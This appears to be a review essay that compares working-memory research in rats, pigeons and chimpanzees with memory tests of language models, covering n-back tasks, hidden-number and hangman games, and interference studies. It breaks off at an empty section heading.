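A rat could do this without remembering where it had been, by always taking the next arm on the left or by avoiding its own scent. But the rats did not follow a fixed order. When the experimenters shut them in the centre and moved the arms around, the rats avoided the places they had visited, not the arms they had entered, which is evidence against scent.

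Robert G. Cook, Michael Brown and Donald Riley tested what rats were remembering in a twelve-arm maze by interrupting them for 15 minutes after two, four, six, eight or ten choices. The rats made the most errors when the interruption came in the middle. If they had been remembering only the arms they had visited, they should have made more errors the later the interruption came. Cook and his colleagues concluded that rats first remember where they have been and later switch to remembering where they still have to go, which keeps the number of places to remember small.

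These rats clearly had a flexible memory for places. It may not be the same capacity as human working memory, since rats can do well in the maze after a delay of several hours. In maze research, "working memory" usually means memory for information that matters only on the current trial, however long the trial lasts. A person who remembers in the evening where they parked that morning is using working memory in this sense, but most psychologists who study humans would call it long-term memory.

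Christoph Völter and colleagues gave chimpanzees a similar problem in 2019, using boxes of food. The researchers hid the boxes for 15 seconds after each choice. The best performers remembered four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, according to BBC Science Focus' *Chimps' working memory "similar to seven-year-old children"*. Like people, the chimpanzees did worse when they had to do a similar task at the same time.

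In *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, the research team says that the chimpanzees, unlike humans, did not use search strategies. Read and colleagues disagree. When identical boxes stayed in place, the chimpanzees chose an end box first 114 times out of 147, and usually chose the box at the other end second. A chimpanzee with this habit makes no mistakes on its first two choices even if it remembers nothing. The habit doesn't help when the boxes are shuffled after each choice, and eight of the nine chimpanzees did worse in that condition. But they then also had to recognise boxes by appearance, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to the habit.

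### Teaching pigeons to forget

If an animal controls its working memory, it should be able to stop remembering something it no longer needs. William Maki and Donna Hegvik tested this in pigeons in 1980. After showing a sample, they signaled whether a memory test was coming. Occasionally they tested the pigeons after the "no test" signal. The pigeons did worse on these surprise tests, as if they had dropped the sample from memory.

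A simpler explanation was that the "no test" signal also meant no food, so a pigeon may have turned away from the screen or become frustrated. In 1995 Karen Roper, Daphna Kaiser and Thomas Zentall removed this difference by following the signal with another task that could earn food. The pigeons still did worse on surprise tests when the other task required them to remember something new, but the effect largely disappeared when the task required no memory.

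The later experiment is much better evidence of a shared capacity because the kind of replacement task mattered. A limited memory that the pigeons reassigned to the new task would explain this, but lost interest would not.

### The chimpanzee that beat university students

The most famous claim about working memory in animals comes from a 2007 Kyoto study, *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. The chimpanzees then practised a version in which touching the first numeral covered the others with white squares.

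In the comparison with people, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed on average once in 120 attempts. The shortest time, 210 milliseconds, is too short to look around the screen.

A young chimpanzee named Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students took this test. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that Ayumu and the students both got about 80% of trials right at the longest exposure. The students' accuracy fell as the exposure shortened, but Ayumu's did not. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans.

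That is a broad conclusion to draw from one young chimpanzee. Ai, the only other chimpanzee in the comparison, scored below the students' average and, like them, got worse with shorter exposures.

The students had also practiced far less. Silberberg and Kearns trained two people on the task to see whether this explained the gap (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, 2009). Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson did the same with two students in 2010, and Read and colleagues report those two students' accuracy.

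| Subjects | Practice | Correct with five numerals at the shortest exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ayumu | Earlier training, then ten sessions of 50 trials | About 79% |
| Nine students in the 2007 study | One session of 50 trials | 40% or less |
| Two people trained by Silberberg and Kearns | Extended practice | Matched Ayumu |
| Two students trained by Cook and Wilson | Extended practice | About 90% |

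Matsuzawa was not persuaded, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quotes him as saying that a chimpanzee can do the task "immediately". Ayumu's scores did stay about the same from his first session with the time limit, but he had already practised with covered numerals.

The evidence that Ayumu has an advantage is better for longer lists. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the test into an online game that attracted about 170 players. With five numerals, 66 of them came within 5% of Ayumu's score. This somewhat overstates how well people do, because Roberts and Quillinan had selected players who already did well with five numerals, and the game always used 1 to 5 without gaps. But Ayumu reportedly gets 80% of trials right with eight numerals, while the best player at nine got 18%. Training closed the gap at five numerals, but we can't tell from that whether it would at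 eight.

It is also unclear how far the test measures working memory. Inoue and Matsuzawa varied how long the numerals were visible, not how long the subject had to remember them. They compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery, the ability to retain a detailed picture of a scene. Read and colleagues reply that a camera-like image is not working memory, and mention that subjects may have used an after-image on the retina. In people, though, this kind of brief visual store holds a symbol's position on the screen for only 150 to 300 milliseconds. Touching five squares takes longer, so Ayumu probably kept the positions in a more durable form.

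The results therefore support the claim that at least one chimpanzee has short-term memory for positions. The difference between his score and the students' is mostly evidence of practice at the task.

### When tests of the same animal disagree

Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one. They base this partly on the earlier version of the numeral task, in which the first numeral stays visible until the chimpanzee touches it and the last is the only square left. With five numerals, the chimpanzee has to remember only three positions. In the timed version, squares cover all five numerals before the first touch, so it has to remember four. By the same count, Ayumu exceeds their estimate.

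Other tests give different figures. In *Spatial memory and monitoring of hidden items through spatial displacements by chimpanzees* (2005), Beran, Beran and Menzel hid one or two pieces of chocolate in a row of containers. The chimpanzees remembered both places when the containers stayed still, but found only one piece after the experimenters rotated them. In a card-matching game that Read and colleagues discuss, chimpanzees did only slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four.

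These tests differ in much more than the number of items, so none of the figures represents the capacity of chimpanzee working memory in general. One remedy is to give the same animals several tests of each ability. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes a study in which 55 chimpanzees were given nine tasks, three for each of three abilities, so researchers could check whether an animal that does well on one task also does well on the others.

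### Testing the cause directly

Behaviour can show that an animal has a limited memory without showing what produces it. In the 1970s Patricia Goldman and Garrett Alexander gave rhesus monkeys a memory task with a 12-second delay while cooling part of their prefrontal cortex to temporarily reduce its activity. Read and colleagues report that cooling had no effect at 9 to 16 months of age, but reduced performance by 7–8% at 19 to 31 months and by 21–25% at 36 months.

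This is stronger evidence than a correlation between brain activity and memory, because the experimenters changed the brain and performance then changed. It also suggests that young monkeys do the task in some other way, which researchers could not have learned from the monkeys' scores alone. Cooling might still have affected attention or movement, so the experiment needs a comparison task that places the same demands on both but has no delay.

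### Five questions for any claim

Claims about language models raise the same problems, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Which capacity is the researcher claiming? In a model, "working memory" might mean the context window or the unwritten intermediate results, and a test of one may reveal nothing about the other.
2. Does the test require that capacity? A model can often look back at the prompt instead.
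3. Are the errors characteristic of it? Lower accuracy on longer lists fits almost any explanation, whereas a tendency to confuse particular items fits fewer.
4. Do different measures agree? A model that does badly on one memory test may have trouble with the instructions or the format, and other tests can show whether the problem goes beyond them.
5. Does the proposed cause survive intervention? Researchers can alter a model's internal activity far more precisely than they can cool a monkey's brain. If they remove the supposed cause and the errors stay the same, they need another explanation.

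## Checking that a memory test tests memory in a language model

The claim that language models have a human-like working memory limit goes back to n-back tests of ChatGPT. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1-, 2- and 3-back. It used 50 sequences of 24 letters at each level, and 8 letters in each sequence matched the one n places earlier. The model received the letters one at a time and had to answer "m" for a match and "-" for anything else.

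Gong and colleagues scored the answers with d′, which is zero for guessing. A subject who catches half the matches and wrongly reports a match on 16% of the other letters has a d′ of about 1. They defined a model's capacity as the n at which its d′ had dropped to around 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo's d′ fell as n rose and was about 1 at 3-back. People also tend to do much worse at 3-back, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT's limit was "strikingly similar to that of humans".

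Both limits are three, but they rest on different criteria. The human limit is the level at which performance typically drops, while the model's is the level at which d′ reaches a cut-off that the researchers chose to suit the difficulty of their task. A stricter cut-off would have given the model a smaller capacity.

Gong and colleagues also found that the limit stayed at about three when they told the model whether its last answer had been right, and when they asked it to think step by step. But the format they required put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could only help with later letters. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they did not look for its limit beyond 3-back because of the cost. They proposed n-back as a benchmark of working memory in language models, and suggested that the scores might reflect general intelligence.

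### Which letter the model compared

Hu and Lewis reused these letter sequences but changed the form of the answer. After each letter, the model had to name the current letter, name the letter n places back, and then state whether the two were the same or different. The answers therefore showed which letter the model had retrieved. Hu and Lewis tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven open models, and showed each one a complete worked sequence before every test.

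| Model | Correct letter at 1-back | At 2-back | At 3-back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

On the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B almost always named the letter one place back instead of two, from the start of the sequence to the end. It was doing the 1-back task nearly perfectly.

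The usual match or no-match score would have hidden this. Since 16 of the 24 letters are not matches, a model that always answers "different" gets 67% right. A model that does 1-back under 2-back instructions gets almost as many right, because neighbouring letters are rarely the same, so it also answers "different" nearly every time. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by using d′, which would be close to zero for both models. But d′ would also be close to zero for a model that followed the right rule and had lost track of the letters. Retrieval accuracy can distinguish these cases.

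Checking which letter a model names is also more informative than scoring its "same" or "different" judgments when the model does fairly well. At 10-back, Llama 3.1 70B judged 72% of letters correctly, only five points better than always answering "different". Yet it named the right letter 57% of the time, while random guessing among the 20 letters in use would be right about 5% of the time.

Hu and Lewis also measured the probability each model assigned to three ready-made sets of answers, one each for the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after a worked example. Gemma 2 27B assigned the highest probability to the 2-back answers only after the example, while Llama 3.1 70B did so with the instructions alone.

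Gemma 2 27B's answers at 2-back began mostly correct, but about halfway through the sequence 1-back answers became more common. Hu and Lewis replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that fitted 1-back. The more of these the context contained, the more often the model went on to give 1-back answers. Supplying correct 2-back answers did much less to keep it on the right task. The model's own early mistakes therefore seem to act as examples of the wrong rule. People can also lose track of a task, but they don't have a written record of their mistakes to look at.

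### What misunderstanding leaves unexplained

If a person always named the previous letter in a 2-back test, the experimenter would assume they had misunderstood and explain the task again. Hu and Lewis tried this with Qwen 1.5 14B. They gave it practice sequences of four letters and corrected its mistakes, but in ten attempts it never got two in a row right.

That is good evidence of misunderstanding, though a subject who finds 2-back too hard might also do 1-back instead. In another experiment, Hu and Lewis had the models recite all of the last n letters before judging, and even the weak ones retrieved far more letters correctly. Reciting spells out what the task requires, but it also lets the model copy each letter forward from its last answer, as a person might by rehearsing aloud, and either could explain the improvement. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding, together with drift,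 accounts for the poor scores "at least in part".

A fixed memory capacity doesn't easily explain differences within one model. Llama 3.1 70B retrieved 93% of letters at 3-back after seeing a full worked sequence, but only 62% after short practice sequences with feedback. At 10-back, it retrieved 57% of letters, which rose to 72% when Hu and Lewis first showed it worked examples of every level from 1-back up. The model had to track the same number of letters in each comparison, so the differences must come from how the researchers taught it the task.

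Misunderstanding the task explains only part of the decline in performance as n increases. For every n up to 9, Llama 3.1 70B assigned higher probability to the answers that fitted its instructions than to those for any other level, yet it still retrieved fewer letters as n increased. Gong, whose earlier study tested ChatGPT, later checked for misunderstanding in 15 other models by working out which n-back rule best fitted their answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or above. Performance fell with n even where the models were following the right rule. Experiments on these models' internal activity suggest that interference from other letters is responsible.

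### Hidden numbers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, also object to n-back, because even a model that understands the task can look back at the letters. They argue that n-back therefore tests how a model uses its context window and does not test working memory directly. They designed three tests in which the crucial information never appears in the text.

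In the simplest test, researchers tell a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it to itself. A fixed reply confirms that it has done so. They then ask whether the number is 1, or 2, and so on, with each question in a separate conversation and 200 questions about each number.

Suppose the model chooses a number before it sees the question, and it answers honestly. The probability that it says yes to 7 is then the probability that it chose 7. It chose exactly one of the ten numbers, so the probabilities that it says yes to each number add up to one.

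Seven of the 17 models never said yes to any number, so their sums were zero. DeepSeek-R1 had a sum of 0.64, Llama 3.1 8B 0.98, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 1.085. Huang and colleagues conclude that current models, including the few whose sums came close to one, do not hold a hidden choice.

They are right not to count a sum of one as success, because a responder with no memory that says yes at random one time in ten would also score one across ten questions. Changing the range of numbers distinguishes this responder from one that really chooses a number, which should score one whatever the range. The random responder would score 0.3 with three numbers and 2 with twenty. GPT-4o scored 2.18 with three numbers, 1.6 with five and 0.08 with twenty, so its near-perfect score with ten was probably a coincidence.

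A sum of zero is also hard to interpret. Any particular guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so a model that favours the most likely answer will say no every time. It would do so even if it had an internal preference for 7, as long as that preference was too weak to overcome the bias towards no. Huang and colleagues accept that a sum other than one could mean either that the model made no choice or that it gave false answers, and their measure cannot distinguish between the two.

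A better test is to ask about several candidates from the same point in one conversation. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret word for another player to guess letter by letter. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted all the clues so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and had not already given the word away. A responder that says yes at random one time in five would pass about 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴), but it would get a perfect score if the researchers only checked that its probabilities of saying yes to the five words added up to 1.

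Four open models passed between 2% and 12% of their games. Their failures also help to distinguish a bias towards "no" from a willingness to agree with anything. When GPT-OSS 20B failed, it typically rejected every word, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed plausible ones. The same four models passed between 76% and 100% of games when a program had each model keep a private note and rewrite it every turn. They evidently understood the game and could answer consistently once they had somewhere to write the word.

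An ordinary chat model needs a note because its reply depends only on the conversation so far and some randomness in picking tokens. If two words fit the conversation equally well and the next question requires a different answer for each, nothing in the input determines which answer is right. Baldelli and colleagues present this as a proof that such a model cannot both keep a word secret and guarantee consistent answers.

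The proof works only for secrets that could have been different after the same conversation. A model that always picks 7 after a certain prompt could stay consistent by picking 7 again for each question, without remembering it, just as a person who always picks the date of their birthday doesn't have to remember their choice. GPT-4o came close to doing this when Huang and colleagues made its choice of tokens less random. It said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, and its sum was 0.985.

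Consistent answers do not prove that a model has stored anything. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are correct and how many are in the right place. The paper simulated a host that had no number. At every turn, the host picked at random one of the numbers that still fitted its earlier answers and scored the guess as if that were the secret. It never contradicted itself, and players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with a host that kept one number throughout.

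The voice version of ChatGPT did much worse. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with it in November 2026, and it contradicted itself in all of them by the seventh turn. In one game, its answers left 73685 as the only possible number, and it then rejected that number. Five games on one account can't give a reliable failure rate, but they show that the problem persists in a recent product.

### Longer games with hidden content

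In Huang and colleagues' second test, the model is asked to think of an object and then answers up to 250 questions that compare it with other objects, for instance whether it is heavier than an elephant. The game ends early if no object on the researchers' list fits all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of its games.

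The researchers then told GPT-4o which object it was supposed to have in mind, and repeated this at every step. It finished 21% of games, and 27.5% when they also gave it the correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on. Nearly three-quarters of games still ended in contradiction even when the model had been given the object and all the relevant facts. This suggests that keeping a hidden object in mind is not the main difficulty, although Huang and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that it is. Small slips are enough to cause this many failures in a game this long, since a model that contradicted itself once in every 200 answers would fail about 71% of the time.

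The mental arithmetic test comes from a magic trick. The researchers ask the model to think of four numbers, repeat them to make a list of eight, and then move and remove numbers in a series of steps, setting one aside along the way. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left always equals the one it set aside. This works because the fourth and eighth numbers in the list of eight are the same, and the model sets one of them aside while the later steps remove every number except the other.

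Without written reasoning, eleven models named two matching numbers in 0% to 26% of trials. Some of these matches will be luck, since two random numbers from 1 to 10 match 10% of the time. Models trained to reason in writing first did much better, with o3-mini succeeding in 96.7% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150. Huang and colleagues do not count this as working memory, because the reasoning is text that the model can read back.

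That is consistent with how psychologists treat people who take notes. But Huang and colleagues report no human scores for any of the tests, and this one would be hard for people too. Adults can typically repeat only six or seven digits in order, and this test requires rearranging a list of eight numbers. Many people would presumably need paper, and nobody would conclude from that that they had no working memory.

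### A stricter capacity than working memory

In a digit span test, the experimenter supplies the digits and the subject has to remember them after they are gone. In Huang and colleagues' test, the model also has to invent the content and commit to it, then keep it through several replies without writing it down. People use working memory to keep a secret number in mind, but psychologists' definition of working memory does not include inventing the number.

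The hidden-number test therefore measures a narrower ability, which we might call private storage between replies. The results are good evidence that ordinary chat models lack this ability, at least for choices that could have gone differently. They are little evidence of what a model can hold while it produces a single token. A model could fail every hidden-number test and still work out and use an unwritten intermediate result, such as John Lennon's name in the "Imagine" example.

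Huang and colleagues are right that a high n-back score does not show that a model has held the letters in memory, but their remedy doesn't reproduce the human test. A person still remembers a letter after it disappears from the screen. If researchers delete a letter from a transformer's context, along with the vectors computed from it, they leave no trace of the letter to test.

The right test depends on the claim. If the claim is that a chatbot can play a fair guessing game, or act as a patient with an undisclosed illness for a medical student to diagnose, the test should measure private storage between replies. If the claim is that a model can keep track of several changing facts in a report, the facts will be in its context in normal use, so there is no reason to hide them during the test.

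### Demands that have nothing to do with memory

A model can also fail a memory test because of some other difficulty in the task. Developmental psychologists know this problem well from young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't hold back an impulsive answer. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the capacity being tested.

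Reducing task demands is different from making a test easier. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still in arithmetic. Putting the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading, so a child may fail even though they can add perfectly well.

Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the more demanding test of word prediction, they asked the model what word was likely to come next. In the less demanding one, they measured the probability it gave to the correct word in the original passage. They also tested judgements of grammar, analogies between patterns of digits, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For the analogies and puzzles, the model had to write out an answer in the more demanding test, while in the less demanding one they compared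 the probabilities it gave to a set of options.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap was larger in smaller models. The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the puzzles. The gap also changed with training. Hu and Frank tested one model, OLMo 7B, on analogies and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and on both tasks the ability showed up earlier with the less demanding method.

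None of these was a memory test, but the result plausibly extends to n-back. An n-back test requires a model to interpret an unusual instruction, keep to an answer format and continue doing both for 24 letters. If small models find this disproportionately hard, their scores will understate their memory. Gong and colleagues took GPT-4's advantage over smaller models as a sign that n-back measures working memory capacity and perhaps general intelligence, but part of that advantage may come from following instructions better. Hu and Lewis's weakest models, which had between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored perfectly at 1-back, so they could manage the answer format. They began to struggle when the instruction changed.

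### Controls for a sound test

A memory test should begin with a check that the model can read a single item. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check for an n-back test that uses the position of an X on a grid. Models saw one grid at a time and had to name the row and column of the X. Qwen2.5 7B got 80.5% right on three-by-three text grids but only 55% on seven-by-seven ones. Yet it tended to do better at n-back on the larger grids. Naming a row and column is evidently harder for the model than judging whether two grids match, so a reading check should require the same kind of answer as the memory test.

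The model's answers also need scoring against rules other than the one in the instructions. Liang, Zhu and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the task had been 1-, 2- or 3-back. The answers fitted 1-back best, whichever task the instructions gave. A decline from 1-back to 3-back in this experiment would be poor evidence of a memory limit, because the model was never doing 3-back.

A bias towards one answer needs a different control. On the smallest grids, the answer was "no match" on practically every trial in more than half of the 1-back sequences. To correct for such bias in letter tests, Gong measured how strongly each model preferred "match" to "no match", set a threshold using 200 practice sequences, and applied it to 1,000 new ones. With this method, a model that favours "no match" can still score well if that preference is weaker when there is a match. Liang, Zhu and colleagues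 found that moving the threshold would not have fixed their models' poor performance at 2- and 3-back, so bias was not the main problem there.

Researchers can stop early mistakes from spreading by showing the model the correct answers to earlier items, as Gong also did. The drawback is that a person taking the test gets no such help. Running the test with and without these answers would show how much of the decline comes from accumulated errors.

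When the content is hidden, the test needs a version in which the model certainly has the information. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model secretly chooses one of ten options. One control condition states the secret option in the prompt, and another says that a different player made the choice. If a method for detecting the secret fails even when the prompt states it, its failure in the main condition is not evidence that the model holds no secret. If the method works just as well when another player supposedly made the choice, it may be detecting the model's guess about a likely option.

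Finally, the researcher has to vary the memory load while keeping everything else the same. In a useful baseline for n-back, the model would compare every letter with one fixed letter named in the instructions. The sequence would be just as long and the answers would have the same form, but the model would not have to keep track of a changing target. If its accuracy fell over the 24 letters in this condition too, something other than the number of letters it had to track would have to be the cause.

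## Comparing a model's errors with human errors

Accuracy on a memory test falls as the list gets longer in people, pigeons and language models, but almost any source of error would produce this decline, so it is weak evidence that their memories work the same way. As in signature testing with animals, the wrong answers are more informative than the accuracy score.

Suppose a patient's chart lists blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125, and a model has to report the latest. If it answers 128, it has reported the right measurement from the wrong time. If it answers 72, which is the patient's pulse, it has mixed up two measurements. If it answers 140, which appears nowhere in the chart, it has made up a reading. All three errors lower the score by the same amount, but they suggest different causes.

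### Old values and new values

Psychologists call interference proactive when old items disrupt memory for new ones, and retroactive when new items disrupt memory for old ones. Suppose someone hears that Anna lives in Paris, then that she has moved to Rome, and later that she has moved to Oslo. Answering "Rome" when asked where she lives now would be a proactive error, and giving the same answer when asked where she lived first would be a retroactive one.

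*Unable to Forget* tested for proactive interference in its main experiment by asking models for the latest values of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Every category received between 3 and 400 values, all shuffled together. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, which means that each doubling lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 10 to 20 updates or from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly, while all but one of the mid-sized models had fallen to zero accuracy by 400 updates.

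The shape of this curve depends on how the researchers arrange the list, so it is not a reliable signature. When they presented the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain load and then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came just before the last one. With more updates, they came from further back. At the heaviest loads, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, though many errors still came from the first few updates. The only wrong values the test lists for a category are old ones, so some errors of this kind are unavoidable, but a model that picked among old values at random would not favour those just before the last one.

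*Unable to Forget* contrasts this decline with earlier human experiments, in which accuracy levels off once interference reaches a certain point. People seem to discard an old association before they store its replacement. However, the paper reports no human scores on its own test, and nobody could remember the latest values of 46 categories through thousands of updates. The earlier experiments used light loads, so we can't infer from their plateau how people would do on this test.

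People can also partly discard information when told to. Instructing models to forget all previous updates to a category raised their accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates per category, and many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. In the exchange, a user asked for the current values, an assistant gave made-up answers, and the user then announced a new set of updates. With this insertion, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

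The old values were still in the context, so their number alone cannot have set the limit. *Learning to Forget* (2026), a follow-up study, attributes the limit to the standard attention mechanism, which it says cannot selectively inhibit outdated entries. This claim is too strong, because attention gives almost no weight to an entry with a low enough score. The fake exchange suggests that models can largely disregard old values if the text presents them as part of a finished task.

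### Which kind of interference is stronger

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), Chattaraj and Raj used the same sequences to ask models for either the first or the last value of each of 46 categories. Thirty-nine models completed the test at every load from 3 to 300 values per category. With three values, these models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on last values.

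The researchers scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, which has a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last ones, by an average of 69.5 points. Cohen's d, here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, was 1.73. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

In people, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than old disrupts new, so the models show the opposite of the typical human pattern. Chattaraj and Raj take the human pattern from earlier research and acknowledge that it depends on the procedure. Long practice with the old material, for instance, can make proactive interference (old disrupting new) the stronger effect. Their test used up to 13,800 pairs, far more than people have to learn in a memory experiment, so they are comparing models under very heavy loads with people under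 light ones.

The gap also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly balanced, with 178 for first values and 170 for last ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22. A score of 22 is about what a model would get if it answered perfectly with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. Interference doesn't easily explain this in a model that could still find the first of 300 values every time, so something else may have gone wrong with its answers. Llama 3.2 3B got 0% of first values right with three values per category and 76% with 300, which is the reverse of what interference should cause. Such cases can't explain a gap that appeared in all 39 models, but they make its size less certain.

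Scores for the two kinds of interference correlated only weakly (r = 0.21). If a single memory capacity determined both, models that resist one kind should also resist the other, so Chattaraj and Raj conclude that two processes are probably involved. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. With 200 or more values, scores for last values also swung from above 85% to below 5% between sessions, which would weaken any correlation. The researchers accept that a single process with two bottlenecks could produce the same results.

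They also classified more than 15,000 wrong answers, including some from 15 models that did not complete every load.

| Type of error | When asked for the first value | When asked for the last value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |
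| A nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The models almost never gave a value from the wrong category, although a value picked at random from the stream would nearly always be from the wrong one. When they made an error, they had usually tracked the value's category but not when it appeared. A person who remembers all of a friend's addresses but not which one is current makes the same kind of mistake, and lures in the n-back task exploit a similar weakness.

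Chattaraj and Raj attach more importance to where the wrong values came from. At light loads, wrong answers for the last value came from early in the list, and wrong answers for the first value came from late in it. They interpret this as opposite biases in retrieval. Random choice would produce much of this contrast, because any other value is earlier than the last one and later than the first. As the lists grew, both kinds of error came on average from around the middle, which random choice would also produce.

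### New combinations and words that were never there

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave a series of classic memory tests mainly to GPT-4.1. Their best evidence of a human-like pattern is the fan effect, in which facts are harder to recognise when their parts also occur in many other facts. For example, suppose someone studies the facts that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the bank, and the doctor is in the park. They are then asked whether the doctor is in the bank, which is a new combination of familiar parts.

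The larger fan experiment paired made-up objects with made-up locations, and each object or location appeared in 1 to 20 facts. GPT-4.1 correctly accepted 97.0% of the studied facts when each part appeared once and 98.8% when each appeared 20 times. Over the same range, it wrongly accepted more new combinations, rising from 16.9% to 52.5%. A 1983 human experiment found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. False acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts per part went from one to four, with no consistent decline in correct acceptances. In a 1977 human experiment, correct acceptances also fell.

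This is stronger evidence than a falling score because it counts against one rival explanation, that GPT-4.1 had lost some of the studied facts. If it had, it should have rejected more of them. Instead, it seems to have judged new combinations partly by how familiar their parts were. Cao and colleagues, like Gong, caution that such a match does not show a shared mechanism.

Some of their other results are less human-like than their summary suggests. GPT-4.1 became less accurate as the list grew from 32 to 40 facts, which they count as a match with people. But they also explain that list length has little or no effect on human recognition once experimenters control for factors such as the delay before the test, so by that standard the model's decline differs from human performance.

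People usually recall the first and last words of a list best, which psychologists call the serial position effect. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word in lists of 12. Perfect scores can't show a difference between positions, so a harder test might still reveal the effect.

People also remember words that were never on the list. After studying "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many of them think they saw "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of such related words, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words, and Cao and colleagues call this consistent with human false memory. People make this error far more often. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people accepted 70% of these words, whereas the three larger models in the paper's own test accepted between 0% and 1.1%. Among the smaller models, Gemma 2 9B accepted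 20% of the related words and no unrelated ones, which looks like a weaker version of the human error. Qwen2 7B accepted 32% of the related words but also 33% of the unrelated ones, so it had a general bias towards answering yes.

*The Price of Meaning* (2026) also reports no false memories of this kind in language models, compared with a rate of about 55% in people. Part of its explanation is that a model can refer to the list while it is in context, but people have no external record to check.

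### How near-perfect recall and strong interference can both occur

The models that de Langis and colleagues tested repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, and Wang and colleagues found near-perfect scores on most of their ten memory tasks. These results are compatible with models' failure to report the latest value of a category they have just read, because repeating digits involves little competition. The model copies the list from start to finish, and each position holds one digit. In the updating tests, every value of a category fits the question, and only their order shows which is the latest.

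One of the ten tasks is a light version of the updating test. Participants read sentences about where people live, some of which report a move, and after every two sentences they say where one person lives now. The score is the largest number of people they track correctly. The human participants averaged 6.79, while six of the nine models scored a perfect 10.

| Test | What competes with the right answer | Models' results |
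| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating digits (Wang and colleagues) | Other digits, each in its own position | All nine perfect up to 20 digits |
| Tracking people who move (Wang and colleagues) | Earlier cities of up to ten people | Six of nine perfect |
| Giving the last value (Chattaraj and Raj) | Between 2 and 299 older values in each of 46 categories | 94% correct at the lightest load, 3% at the heaviest |

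Llama 3.3 70B repeated the digits and tracked the ten people perfectly, but scored only 100 out of about 188 for last values. Since the same model took all three tests, the difference must come from the task and the load. A model can therefore show near-perfect recall on one test and strong interference on another. Even with every item available, it can choose the wrong one when many items fit the same question.

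Models also differ in how well they resist interference. *Unable to Forget* suggests that limited resistance is inherent in transformers, but its experiments ended in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, lost little accuracy even at loads where most of the other models failed, so the basic design alone does not determine how severe the problem is. Newer models may do better still.

### Giving a model a smaller memory

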